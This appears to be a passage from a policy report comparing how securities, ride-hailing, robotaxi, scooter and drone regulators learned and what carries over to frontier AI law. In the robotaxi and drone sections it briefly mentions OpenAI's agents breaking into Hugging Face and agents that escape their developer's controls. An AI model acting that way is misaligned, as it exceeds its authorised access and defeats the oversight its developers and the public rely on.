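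The *Howey* test served the SEC well in court, and the agency was ahead on most of the issues when it abandoned the Coinbase case. But exchanges could not use the test to determine in advance which of several hundred tokens they could list. The test also gave the SEC power over a token only if the token was a security, which encouraged the agency to argue that nearly every token was one. An agency that regulates a new technology through an old definition may assign its best lawyers to arguing over the definition and have fewer left to address the harm.

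*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2024, made it harder for federal agencies to stretch statutes in this way. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and they must respect any discretion a statute gives an agency, within the limits of that discretion.

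The *Loper Bright* ruling did limited damage to the SEC's crypto cases, because courts wrote the *Howey* test and had always applied it themselves. It matters more for AI. Suppose a federal agency decided that an existing law on consumer products or computer access covered the training of frontier models. Under *Chevron*, the agency might have won by showing that its reading was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one, about a technology that no one in Congress had imagined when the law passed.

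New York's office, DIGIT, is in a better position. State courts apply their own rules on deference, so *Loper Bright* doesn't bind them when they interpret New York law. The RAISE Act also defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them, and it gives the office express authority to make rules. DIGIT therefore won't need to rely on an older legal test, like *Howey*, to establish its authority. It still faces other dangers, such as a federal law or lawsuit aimed at state AI rules.

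Congress tried to settle how to regulate crypto with the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (the Clarity Act), which the House passed in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. The bill would have given the CFTC authority over trading in most tokens and left the SEC in charge of sales of new tokens that raise money for a project. It stalled in the Senate in September 2026, even though the industry had spent heavily on elections, and the CFTC turned to its own rule proposal instead.

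That proposal will have to rely on statutes that Congress wrote before crypto existed, and *Loper Bright* will apply to it. A future commission could also reverse it, as the SEC reversed Gensler's policy, whereas only Congress could undo the Clarity Act. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start over in both chambers. By then, more than nine years will have passed since the SEC's report on The DAO. One case is weak evidence for a prediction, but it suggests that federal agencies may have to handle AI for years with the powers they already have.

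### What the SEC's experience is good for

In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest when they use predictive technology, including AI, to influence investors. Firms objected that the proposal's definition of this technology would cover something as simple as a spreadsheet. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025, but a later commission could use the draft and the large file of objections.

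The SEC's enforcement cases have been more productive. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million on the claim that AI completed its customers' purchases. According to the complaint, contract workers completed them by hand. In December 2025 the SEC sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four investment clubs, accusing them of taking at least $14 million from people they had attracted with supposedly AI-generated tips.

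The last case is an old kind of fraud marketed with both crypto and AI. A lawyer who had spent five years on fake token sales could start work on it immediately. All of these cases require investigators to trace the money, find the employee who objected, and compare the sales pitch with the internal messages. Hardly any of this work depends on understanding neural networks. In the Nate case, the important fact was that the product used barely any AI.

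The SEC therefore scores well on transfer, but for a different problem from the one frontier AI laws address. When investors lose money to a fake AI company, the harm is low-stakes in this report's sense, even though the technology is high-stakes. An AI laboratory could describe its business honestly to investors and still train a dangerous model.

One regulator, Jay Clayton, went from cryptocurrency to frontier AI. He chaired the SEC when it created its Cyber Unit, and he is now director of national intelligence and runs the federal Super Intelligence Force. He was probably chosen to run the force more for his current office and the president's trust in him than for the SEC's knowledge of tokens. But he has seen an agency build a specialist unit for a technology that its founding statutes never mentioned, and few other officials in his position have.

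Frontier AI law is closest to financial enforcement in the RAISE Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York took the provision from California, but securities lawyers have argued over those words for ninety years. Suppose a developer publishes that its safeguards reliably stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, while its staff have written that the safeguards often fail. A lawyer from ASSET with an ordinary fraud background could probably win that case on the messages alone. If the staff had wrongly believed the claim, there would be no such messages. The Act also excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the state would need someone able to show that the tests behind the claim were too poor for a competent researcher to rely on.

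## Case histories of ride-hailing and scooter regulators

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated ride-hailing and then driverless cars in the same rulemaking, so the docket shows how one agency applied its experience with one technology to another. The Commission is best known for regulating electricity and telephone companies, but it also licenses limousines and other vehicles that carry passengers for hire. It opened the rulemaking, R.12-12-011, on December 20, 2012, to address app-based rides, and kept adding decisions to the docket until August 2025.

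### What the Commission gained from ride-hailing

A few weeks before it opened the docket, the Commission fined Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, Sidecar, $20,000 each for carrying passengers without a permit. In September 2013 it legalised their services by creating a permit for "transportation network companies". Its rules, the first statewide ones for ride-hailing in the country, gave cities no say over who could operate. Companies had to check drivers' criminal records, carry $1 million of insurance per incident, put cars through a 19-point inspection and send the Commission annual reports.

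The dispute also gave the Commission a legal argument that it would need again. Some early ride-hailing passengers had paid "donations" instead of fares, so the Commission had to decide whether it could regulate rides that were nominally free. It cited its 1964 ruling about a skating arena and concluded that a free ride still counts as "for compensation" if the business behind it benefits.

The Commission also learned to enforce its reporting rules. Uber left required data out of its early reports and in January 2016 paid a $7.6 million fine. But the Commission kept the companies' reports confidential, so San Francisco's transport planners couldn't use them. In 2017 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) published its own count of about 170,000 ride-hailing trips on a typical weekday, using data that researchers at Northeastern University had collected from the companies'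 apps. The city thus learned to work out how ride-hailing affected its streets without the state's data.

### The same docket without the driver

In September 2017 Cruise (General Motors' self-driving company), Lyft and a subsidiary of Uber petitioned the Commission over how the 2013 decision should apply to self-driving cars. Uber thought the existing permits would work with minor changes. Lyft wanted to add the cars to its ride-hailing platform. Cruise argued that the Commission had no authority over test rides, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did not let companies charge for them. Transport agencies in San Francisco and Los Angeles disputed Lyft's view that the ride-hailing model could work for driverless cars.

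The Commission used the skating arena reasoning to reject Cruise's argument. A company that gives free test rides gains passenger feedback and publicity, so the rides are "for compensation", according to CPUC's *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018). This is a clear case of officials refining a legal tool on one technology and then using it successfully on another.

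The Commission required robotaxi companies to hold a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine firms hold, rather than the ride-hailing permit it had created in 2013. Much of what carried over to robotaxis was therefore older than Uber, and the Commission might have had it ready even if ride-hailing had never existed.

The 2018 decision set up two pilot programmes, one with a safety driver and one without. Companies could not charge fares, and they had to run the cars on California roads for 30 days before carrying the public. They also had to report every quarter on miles travelled, time spent waiting between trips, the number of passengers, and requests for wheelchair-accessible rides. San Francisco and Los Angeles had asked for nearly all of these figures, for ride-hailing as well as for robotaxis. The Commission copied one item without much thought, requiring companies in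 both pilots, including the one with no driver, to count the accessible rides "declined by the driver".

Two years later, CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) let companies charge fares. Seven companies had joined the pilot with safety drivers and driven more than 600,000 miles, but none had received a permit for the driverless pilot. The Commission still authorised paid driverless rides, as long as each company submitted a Passenger Safety Plan explaining how it would protect people riding without a driver, for example from harassment by a stranger in a shared car. The public could comment on each plan.

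The Commission took much of its reporting requirements from ride-hailing. For shared rides, it reused the complaint and incident reports it had required of ride-hailing companies since 2016. It also asked for mileage in "periods 1, 2 and 3", the ride-hailing terms for waiting for a request, driving to the passenger and carrying the passenger. The Commission showed one sign of learning from its own earlier practice when it made the quarterly reports public unless a company could justify secrecy, a few months after it had stopped presuming ride-hailing reports were confidential.

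### A chain of trust in vehicle safety

The Commission left it to the DMV to judge whether the cars drove safely. It required every company to hold a DMV permit first, and when San Francisco's airport worried that the cars could not interpret hand signals, the Commission called the concern serious and left that to the DMV too. The four goals it adopted in 2020 covered passenger safety, wider access to the technology, transport for disadvantaged communities, and pollution, and none concerned how the vehicle drives.

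This division of labour was sensible. The DMV had regulated the testing of self-driving cars since 2014, required reports of every collision, and published an annual count of the times each company's cars had dropped out of autonomous mode. The Commission had nothing comparable. It had learned about insurance, background checks and complaints from years of regulating ride-hailing, but very little about how to judge whether a car could drive itself.

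The Commission relied on the DMV, which in turn relied largely on the manufacturer's tests. To issue a deployment permit, the DMV had to agree that the technology was designed to obey traffic law, and that the manufacturer had tested its vehicles and judged them safe. New York's RAISE Act relies on AI developers in much the same way.

### From Cruise's first permit to its suspension

Cruise applied for the first permit to charge fares for driverless rides in November 2021. It proposed running up to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., except in heavy rain or fog. The California Public Utilities Commission granted the permit in *Resolution Approving Cruise LLC's Application* (2022), after staff found the safety plan complete and its strategies reasonable for that limited service. The Commission conceded that it had too little data to weigh the cars' safety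 risks against their benefits.

Twenty groups and politicians wrote to support the application. Disability Rights California protested that Cruise offered no wheelchair-accessible cars, and San Francisco's agencies made the same objection. The agencies also complained that Cruise's cars stopped in traffic lanes to let passengers in and out. Cruise replied that the DMV was responsible for how its cars handled parking spaces, traffic officers and emergency vehicles, and the city for enforcing traffic rules. But at that time police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation.

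In dealing with robotaxis, San Francisco's agencies drew heavily on what had happened with ride-hailing. Ride-hailing companies had offered hardly any cars for wheelchair users, and in 2018 the legislature had to impose a charge on each trip to pay for some. Officials feared a repeat and wanted measurable targets on access, along with data detailed enough to show how the cars affected traffic. Streetsblog California argued that the vehicles should be designed for wheelchair users from the start, because later conversions are expensive and prone to failure.

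The Commission adopted the Passenger Safety Plan that the agencies had proposed. In 2020, however, it declined to give them the power to approve or refuse robotaxi service city by city, because that would give every municipality a veto. SFMTA sought a rehearing in its *Application of San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, and in 2021 the Commission modified its decision but kept the main structure.

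On August 10, 2023, the Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its larger rival, Waymo, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Genevieve Shiroma, who had written the 2020 decision, dissented. John Reynolds, who voted in favor, had been a lawyer at Cruise. No commissioner who had voted on the 2013 ride-hailing rules was still in office, so any knowledge the Commission retained from that work was with its staff and in its files.

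San Francisco challenged the Waymo approval. In its filing, the SFMTA (the city's transport agency) said that the Commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents of street interference by driverless cars, reported by the public and city workers, but had not investigated them. A state appeal court ruled against the city, finding that Waymo's application met the requirements the Commission had set in 2020, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. Those requirements were mostly about passengers, so a company could meet them even if its cars got in the way of fire engines.

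The DMV acted faster. Eight days after the vote, following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire truck, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars an unreasonable risk to the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety.

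The DMV said Cruise first showed it video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this account. Cruise also left out the dragging when it described the crash to the Commission, and took more than two weeks to send the full video. It later paid the Commission $112,500 over the omission. Cruise never resumed its California service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

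The Commission's main safety document, the Passenger Safety Plan, had no bearing on the crash because the injured woman was a pedestrian. The quarterly reports, which totaled complaints, could not have revealed within days that Cruise had left out the worst part of the accident. To find that out, somebody had to ask for the whole video and compare it with what Cruise had said.

### What the Commission reused and what it lacked

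| Tool | Where it came from | How it worked on robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | Limousine regulation, before ride-hailing | Usable, but written for vehicles with drivers |
| Free rides count as "compensation" | A 1964 ruling, revived for ride-hailing in 2013 | Brought free test rides under the Commission's rules |
| Periodic data reports | Ride-hailing rules, with items that cities had asked for | Public and regular, but too slow and general for a serious crash |
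| 19-point vehicle inspection | Ride-hailing and limousine rules | Poor fit: it includes mirrors and a speedometer |
| Passenger Safety Plan | New in 2020 | Covers the people in the car, not those in the street |
| Safety rules for children riding alone | Ride-hailing rules of 2024 | Proposed as a model, still undecided |
| Power to judge how a vehicle drives | None | The Commission relied on the DMV |

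The inspection rule shows how an existing requirement can become a nuisance when regulators keep it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals, and it had to apply for an exemption from an inspection that covers windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors and the adjustment of the driver's seat. Exemptions in the pilot programme could last only 24 months in total because officials had assumed that pilots end quickly, but this pilot began in 2018 and is still running. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, would end the need for such exemptions where the law does not require the equipment.

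### The new rulemaking

The Commission closed R.12-12-011 on August 28, 2025, and opened a successor, R.25-08-013, the same day. CPUC (2025) describes the new proceeding as a continuation whose scope includes shared rides, airports, children travelling alone, and partnerships between robotaxi operators and other carriers. CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules* suggests that many of the 2024 ride-hailing rules on unaccompanied minors, such as live trip tracking for parents, could apply to robotaxis with changes.

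The September 2026 proposal also shows that the Commission had no clear procedure for restoring a company's authority after a suspension. It had automatically suspended Cruise's authority when the DMV did. The 2018 decision required the Commission to decide whether a company could safely resume service, but the 2020 decision mentioned only the DMV's reinstatement. Cruise withdrew before the Commission had to resolve this difference, and nearly three years after the suspension the Commission was still working on it.

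Under the proposal, staff could reinstate a company once the DMV had done so and the company had shown that it had fixed the problem. The SFMTA and San Francisco's airport wanted staff to be able to reinstate only pilots with a safety driver, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the Commission. This looks like a lesson from Cruise that the city had remembered better than the state. The proposal does let staff refer novel or disputed cases to the commissioners and write a guidebook for the programme. A guidebook is a modest form of institutional memory, but Alastair Stark found that governments neglect this kind of record.

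The Commission has a good written record but perhaps too few people. In a separate ride-hailing case, its staff asked to change the deadlines for two reports due at the end of 2026 because of "workload concerns". Meanwhile, Waymo's Bay Area ridership rose by nearly 500 percent in 19 months, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Autonomous car use in California surges 500% since 2024* (2026). In August 2026, Commission staff approved another Waymo filing, submitted in January (CPUC letter, 2026).

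The DMV expanded its own role in April by adopting regulations that allow driverless heavy trucks and extend safety oversight for every class of autonomous vehicle, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). Cities are also regaining a little power. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a new state law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and will require better operator support from 2028. San Francisco had documented such obstructions for years before the law gave cities a way to act on them.

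On October 29, ride-hailing drivers and local officials rallied outside the Commission to demand a greater role for cities, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. According to Hale (2026) in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, the Commission has since voted 5 to 0 to drop its own approval step for robotaxi service at airports, while still requiring the airport's consent. If so, the final rule is looser than the September draft, which required companies to get written approval from Commission staff for driverless airport service.

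### Scooters and the shared data standard

Cities had far more control over scooters than over ride-hailing or robotaxis, because the scooters stood on city sidewalks. Bird launched in Santa Monica in September 2017 without the city's approval, and the city prosecuted it. In February 2018 the company agreed to pay more than $300,000. A few weeks later, Bird, Lime and Spin put scooters on San Francisco's streets, again without asking. Within about a month the city's supervisors passed a law requiring permits, and the companies had to remove their scooters by early June.

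Twelve companies applied for scooter permits in San Francisco. In August 2018 the SFMTA chose Scoot and Skip, which had not launched scooters in the city that spring, and let each start with 625. Companies paid a $5,000 application fee, $25,000 a year for the permit and $10,000 towards repairing public property. The agency could raise the cap if a company behaved well or decline to renew its permit, which gave the agency considerable leverage at little expense. New York's financial regulator also used entry control and fees on crypto, but San Francisco had them working in months rather than years.

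Los Angeles had allowed tens of thousands of scooters, too many to count by eye. In 2018 its transport department, LADOT, created the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a common computer format in which companies send a city the location and status of their vehicles. Cities can use this data to check whether a company has exceeded its cap or left scooters in a forbidden area. Because the format is open, other cities could adopt it without paying for their own. In 2019 LADOT helped move it to a new nonprofit, the Open Mobility Foundation, and more than a hundred cities and agencies have since used it.

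Uber, which then owned the scooter company Jump, refused to share near-real-time trip data through MDS, and Los Angeles suspended Jump's permit in 2019. Uber sued, then gave up the scooter business. Riders also sued over privacy, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that collecting the data was not an unconstitutional search. Cities were left with a working data system, staff who knew how to use it, and a court ruling in their favor.

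The knowledge spread partly through people changing jobs. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, who ran the Open Mobility Foundation, became Boston's chief of streets in 2021. Seleta Reynolds, who led LADOT when it created MDS, moved to the Los Angeles region's transit agency in 2022. By the usual staffing measures, her move was a loss for Los Angeles, but the foundation maintained the standard and her experience stayed in the region.

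The Mobility Data Specification (MDS) would have suited robotaxis fairly well, since its second version can describe taxis, ride-hailing cars and delivery robots as well as scooters. But California cities had no authority to require it. In 2020, LADOT and San Francisco's agencies asked the California Public Utilities Commission for power to request data directly from robotaxi companies. The Commission instead collected quarterly reports giving the census tracts where each trip began and ended. Cities could see a scooter's position within minutes but learned roughly where a robotaxi had been only months later. City staff had kept a capacity that fitted the new technology, but state law stopped cities from using it.

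The location-data format itself is of almost no use for advanced AI, because a language model has no location to report. But the method cities used to set it might be useful. They agreed on one format before each company could impose its own, and states could do the same for AI incident reports.

### San Francisco's Office of Emerging Technology

San Francisco also tried to apply the lesson of the scooter dispute, that companies should ask before they launch, to other new technologies. A working group of officials, companies and residents reported in early 2019, and that December the supervisors voted to create an Office of Emerging Technology within the city's public works department. A company that wanted to test a new device on sidewalks or other public property would apply to this office, even if no existing permit covered the device.

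This was social learning in Peter May's terms, because the city redefined the problem from scooters to any untested product that uses public space. The office began work just before the pandemic and has had little public profile since. It also had no power over robotaxis, the next big arrival, because they operate under state permits.

The CPUC does not list the office among the public agencies that took part in the 2020 robotaxi decision. San Francisco's objections came from the SFMTA, the SFCTA and the airport, and later from the Mayor's Office of Disability. Jeffrey Tumlin, the SFMTA's director, and Tilly Chang, who had led the SFCTA since 2013, signed the comments in 2020. The official named in the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) was Viktoriya Wise, director of its streets division. The agency continued to make its case after its leadership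 changed, which is better evidence of retention than the existence of a special office.

The scooter staff did not become the city's AI regulators either. San Francisco's AI rules mostly cover software that its own departments use, and its technology department handles them. The clearer link between robotaxis and frontier AI in California is State Senator Scott Wiener, who represents San Francisco and wrote SB 53. He told a 2026 symposium on autonomous vehicles that rules should protect the public "without strangling technology". Piedmont Exedra reports that he also warned against requirements that companies could not possibly meet.

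### Whether robotaxis can stand in for advanced AI

Robotaxis are the closest of these technologies to frontier AI. Both depend on learned software that its makers can't fully explain, and a single update can change every copy at once. The same failure can therefore occur in many places together, which is unlikely with human drivers. During a large blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped working and caused traffic jams.

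The most important difference is how regulators can measure risk. If robotaxis were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, who cause r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths in n miles would be about e^(-rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/r. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. The 600,000 miles behind the Commission's 2020 decision were far too few, because human drivers would cover that distance without a death more than 99 times out of 100.

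Robotaxi companies can drive enough miles for regulators to measure their safety. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. Regulators could compare its cars with human drivers on minor collisions and injuries long before they had enough data on deaths, which are much rarer. They have no comparable data on AI catastrophes. If the public would accept one no more than once in a thousand years, showing with 95% confidence that the risk was that low would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the count would start over with each new model.

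The DMV also approves each service within an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as the area, road types, speeds, weather and hours. Officials can widen the domain in steps, as they did when Cruise began with 30 cars at night. A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary, because the same software writes poems, finds flaws in computer networks and answers questions about viruses. A developer can limit who uses a model or what it will answer, but it can't draw those limits on a map. When the DMV suspended Cruise, the company could take its cars off the road, but nobody can recall a model whose files are already on thousands of computers.

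So success with robotaxis would be weak evidence that a regulator could judge catastrophic risk from AI. The Cruise case is more useful as evidence of the information gap between companies and regulators, since Cruise knew within hours what its car had done and officials did not. California faced the same gap in July 2026 with the break-in at Hugging Face. Unlike the state's emergency managers in that case, the DMV could obtain video from a company that needed its permit, and it could suspend the permit when it thought the company's account was incomplete.

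SB 53 gives no role to the DMV or the Commission, and Cal OES has no permit it can suspend. The Sacramento officials with the most experience of an AI company leaving the worst part of an accident out of its account work at the DMV, and Cal OES would have to contact them on its own initiative.

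## The case history of the drone regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has judged whether aircraft are safe to fly since 1958, whereas California's utilities commission had never judged how a vehicle drives. When drones arrived, the FAA already had engineers, inspectors and a long history of studying accidents. It should therefore have been more likely than any other agency to learn from one of these fights how to regulate machines that run on software.

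### Exemptions and the first drone rule

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress told the FAA to fit drones into the national airspace, and the FAA opened a drone office that year. Section 333 of the Act let some drones fly before there were any rules for them, without the airworthiness certificate that other aircraft need. The FAA began granting these exemptions in September 2014, more than two and a half years after the Act passed.

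Early applications took up to 215 days, according to *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General. In 2015 the FAA hired contractors and gave them a template so they could quickly process applications that closely resembled earlier ones. Monthly approvals rose from 34 in March to 314 in May, and the total passed 5,500 by the summer of 2016. The agency had become much better at processing applications but hardly better at knowing who was flying where. Nobody checked that operators met the conditions of their approvals, and the auditors found some flying without the required pilot's licence. Many applicants had used lawyers, and for them the FAA might have only the lawyer's address.

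Part 107, the rule for small commercial drones, followed in June 2016, four years and four months after the Act. It let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone under 55 pounds in daylight, within sight and generally below 400 feet. Operators who wanted to do more could apply for a waiver by showing that their plan was equally safe.

Waivers produced the clearest case of learning in the FAA's drone work. Most early waivers were for night flying. After several years of these flights, the FAA changed the rule in 2021 so that trained pilots with a suitable light on the drone no longer needed a waiver. Peter May would call this instrumental learning, and it took about four and a half years.

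### The registration case

Pilots and others reported more than 1,100 drone sightings to the FAA in 2015, up from 238 the year before. The agency responded by requiring owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register them. It had the system running in about two months and received more than 500,000 registrations in the first year.

But the 2012 Act also said that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". John Taylor, a hobbyist representing himself, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for him in *Taylor v. Huerta*. The judges thought the wording was clear and that only Congress could change it. Congress restored registration that December through a clause in the annual defence bill, and in 2018 it replaced the hobbyist exception with a narrower one.

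The FAA's quickest drone measure was also the one that a court struck down. The ruling set the agency back only about seven months, because Congress wanted the register too. An agency that stretched an old statute to cover AI models could lose in the same way, more easily since *Loper Bright*, and could not count on Congress to step in as quickly.

### Automated approvals and remote identification

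Part 107 drones need permission to fly near most airports, and at first FAA staff handled the requests by hand. In November 2018 the inspector general reported a significant backlog. By then the FAA was introducing a better method across the country. It had divided the airspace around airports into a grid and set a maximum height for each square, so private companies' apps could check a request against the grid and approve it within seconds. This worked because the FAA's experts had made the difficult judgements in advance and expressed them as numbers. Nobody can yet set limits this way for the dangerous capabilities of an AI model.

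Remote identification took much longer. Congress asked for it in 2016, the FAA issued the rule in January 2021, and enforcement began in March 2024. Most drones must now broadcast an identifying number, their position and the location of their operator or take-off point. The FAA decided what a drone must broadcast, and ASTM International, a private standards body, worked out the technical details.

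A similar identifier might help with AI agents. If OpenAI's agents had carried one when they broke into Hugging Face, the company might have learned sooner whom to call. But an agent that has escaped its developer's controls may well not carry one, just as someone flying drugs into a prison is unlikely to leave the drone's broadcast on.

### Part 108, still unfinished

Package delivery and long pipeline inspections require drones to fly beyond their operator's sight. The FAA set up a committee on such flights in June 2021, and the committee reported in March 2022. The FAA then missed Congress's September 2024 deadline for a draft rule. Robbins, who leads the drone industry's trade association, complained to Congress that the agency still had not published a draft 39 months after the committee's report. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to publish a proposal within 30 days, and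 it published one on August 7.

As of December 3, 2026, the proposed rule, Part 108, was not final and had been under White House review since July 10, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The legal deadline is December 7. Until the rule takes effect, operators need a waiver or exemption, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

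Some of the delay comes from a conflict over right of way that more competent officials could not settle. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters don't have to broadcast their position, and under the proposal they would sometimes have to give way to drones. Their pilots objected, and the FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026.

| Step | Time taken | Tool it left |
|---|---|---|
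| Exemptions | 2 years 7 months from the 2012 Act to the first approvals | Case-by-case approval, still in use for larger drones |
| Part 107 | 4 years 4 months from the Act | A written test for pilots, and waivers |
| Registration | About 2 months, plus 7 months to repair the court loss | A register of owners |
| Automated airspace approval | A little over 2 years from Part 107 to nationwide use | Private apps that apply limits set by the FAA |
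| Remote identification | 4.5 years to a rule, then 3 more to enforcement | Broadcast identity, built on a private technical standard |
| Part 108 | 5.5 years since the committee began, unfinished on December 3, 2026 | If adopted, approval of routine operations, with manufacturers declaring that their drones meet accepted standards |

### What auditors found about staff and skills

In 2016 the FAA's inspectors had no classroom training on drones, only two online courses, the newer of which was last revised in January 2014. Each field office named one or two inspectors as drone contacts, who joined a weekly call with headquarters. At three of the four offices auditors visited, inspectors were frustrated that the calls didn't answer their questions. Reports also went unread, and one FAA office had information that an approved operator was regularly flying at night, in violation of its approval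 conditions, but passed it on only when an inspector asked four months later.

Two years after that audit, the FAA was refusing 73 percent of requests for waivers, such as those to fly over people or beyond the pilot's sight, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018). It often refused because applicants had not supplied enough information. Few operators had ever been inspected. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OIG Audit Results Released on FAA Drone Waiver Processes* (2018) reports that the auditors told the FAA to determine whether it had enough staff to review the requests, which suggests that the agency did not know.

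The later audits are more mixed. McNabb (2025) reports in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* that approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, and that the time to certify a drone delivery company fell from an average of two and a half years to between six and eight months. The faster certification suggests that the agency learned something about the process.

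It is less clear what the FAA learned about the drones themselves. By the time of the 2025 audit, its main trial programme, BEYOND, had logged more than 44,000 flights beyond the operator's sight, but a human observer was watching the airspace in about 98 percent of them. Two of the eight lead participants accounted for 95 percent of the flights. The data therefore mostly cover a few companies' drones under human supervision, while the question for Part 108 is how drones behave without it.

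Staff turnover also did some damage. In 2022 the DOT Office of Inspector General blamed staff changes and poor coordination between FAA offices for some of the trouble in BEYOND's predecessor. In BEYOND, McNabb reports, changes of programme manager affected seven of the eight lead participants. These changes matter a good deal to a company halfway through a long application, which needs a contact who knows its file.

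The FAA also struggled to use the data it collected. GAO found in 2020 that the agency gathered data from its drone test sites but had no plan for analysing them. The 2025 audit found that the BEYOND data were of limited use for writing rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation said in August 2026 that the same programme had produced critical data for Part 108. Both could be partly right, since officials can learn from watching a trial even if the data it produces are poor, but the auditors had less reason to overstate the programme's value.

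GAO's *Drones* (2023) recommended a formal process for recording lessons, and in April 2024 the FAA adopted one, with written steps and named responsibilities. Alastair Stark's work on institutional amnesia would suggest a similar remedy. Yet when GAO checked in March 2026, the FAA was analysing lessons that applicants sent in through a website, but not its own reviews of waiver requests, where its staff do most of their thinking about risk. Officials who leave therefore still take much of that reasoning with them.

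### The drone office in 2025 and 2026

Writing Part 108 took up much of the drone staff's attention in 2025. In August, FAA officials told GAO they had produced no other guidance on flights beyond the operator's sight because they had been concentrating on the proposed rule.

In January 2026 the FAA announced the largest reorganisation in its history, which put drones, air taxis and supersonic aircraft under a new Office of Advanced Aviation Technologies. These had never before shared a single top-level office, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Reorg Puts AAM, Drones and BVLOS Under “Advanced Aviation Technologies” Office*. The drone office began in 2012 inside the division that oversees pilots and airlines, and from 2015 the FAA moved it out of that division and had it report to the head of aviation safety. Each move has brought the office closer to the top of the agency, which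 should help it get money and political backing, but Stark thinks this kind of churn makes agencies lose what they have learned.

Jessica Jones has run the new office since February. She joined the FAA in 2011, and her earlier work included air traffic controller hiring and a rule on light aircraft, according to Business Aviation Insider's *FAA’s New Chief of Advanced Aviation Tech Reveals What’s Next* (2026). She knows the agency well, though these posts were not in drone regulation.

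Behm (2026), from the inspector general's office, told Congress in March that a shortage of inspectors made it hard for the FAA to complete all its required safety inspections. At the FAA office that oversees the airline SkyWest, turnover among managers had led to a loss of institutional knowledge and delayed the correction of violations. Field inspectors oversee drone operators as well as airlines, and an inspector with too little time will probably visit the airline first.

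### Who wrote the AI roadmap

The FAA published a plan for AI in aircraft in August 2024. The plan began with a research advisory committee's 2022 recommendation that the agency start work on assuring the safety of AI. According to Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the FAA hired a chief scientist for AI that June and began writing the plan in May 2023. Pham, who holds that post, credits the European aviation regulator, whose first AI roadmap dates from February 2020. He doesn't mention the drone office. Drone staff may have commented on drafts, but the plan seems to have come from the people who certify aircraft and their software.

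Drone regulators faced the same problem that troubles regulators of frontier AI. Aviation engineers normally assure safety by having a designer explain every aspect of a system, but nobody can do that for software that has learned its task from data. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes keeping existing safety requirements wherever they work, relying on industry standards, and beginning with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in flight. Each new version of learned AI must go through safety assurance again.

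Most of this is older than drones. Aircraft certification has long used industry standards and tests proportionate to risk. In the roadmap, drones matter mainly as a way to practise. The FAA calls small ones "ideal vehicles and operations to gain early experience" with AI, as Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports. So the agency believes that low-stakes technology can prepare it for higher stakes, but in 2024 it still described that preparation as something to come.

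The FAA wrote the roadmap only for aviation. Its authority covers the safe flight of civil aircraft, and it writes that one should "place AI within the aviation context rather than aviation within an AI context". The rule about fixed software would suit many language models, because developers release them in distinct versions. But the developer must also consider in advance the range of conditions that the system will meet. A general-purpose model, unlike an autopilot, has no such range, as the comparison with robotaxis showed.

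### A proposal to rehearse on drones

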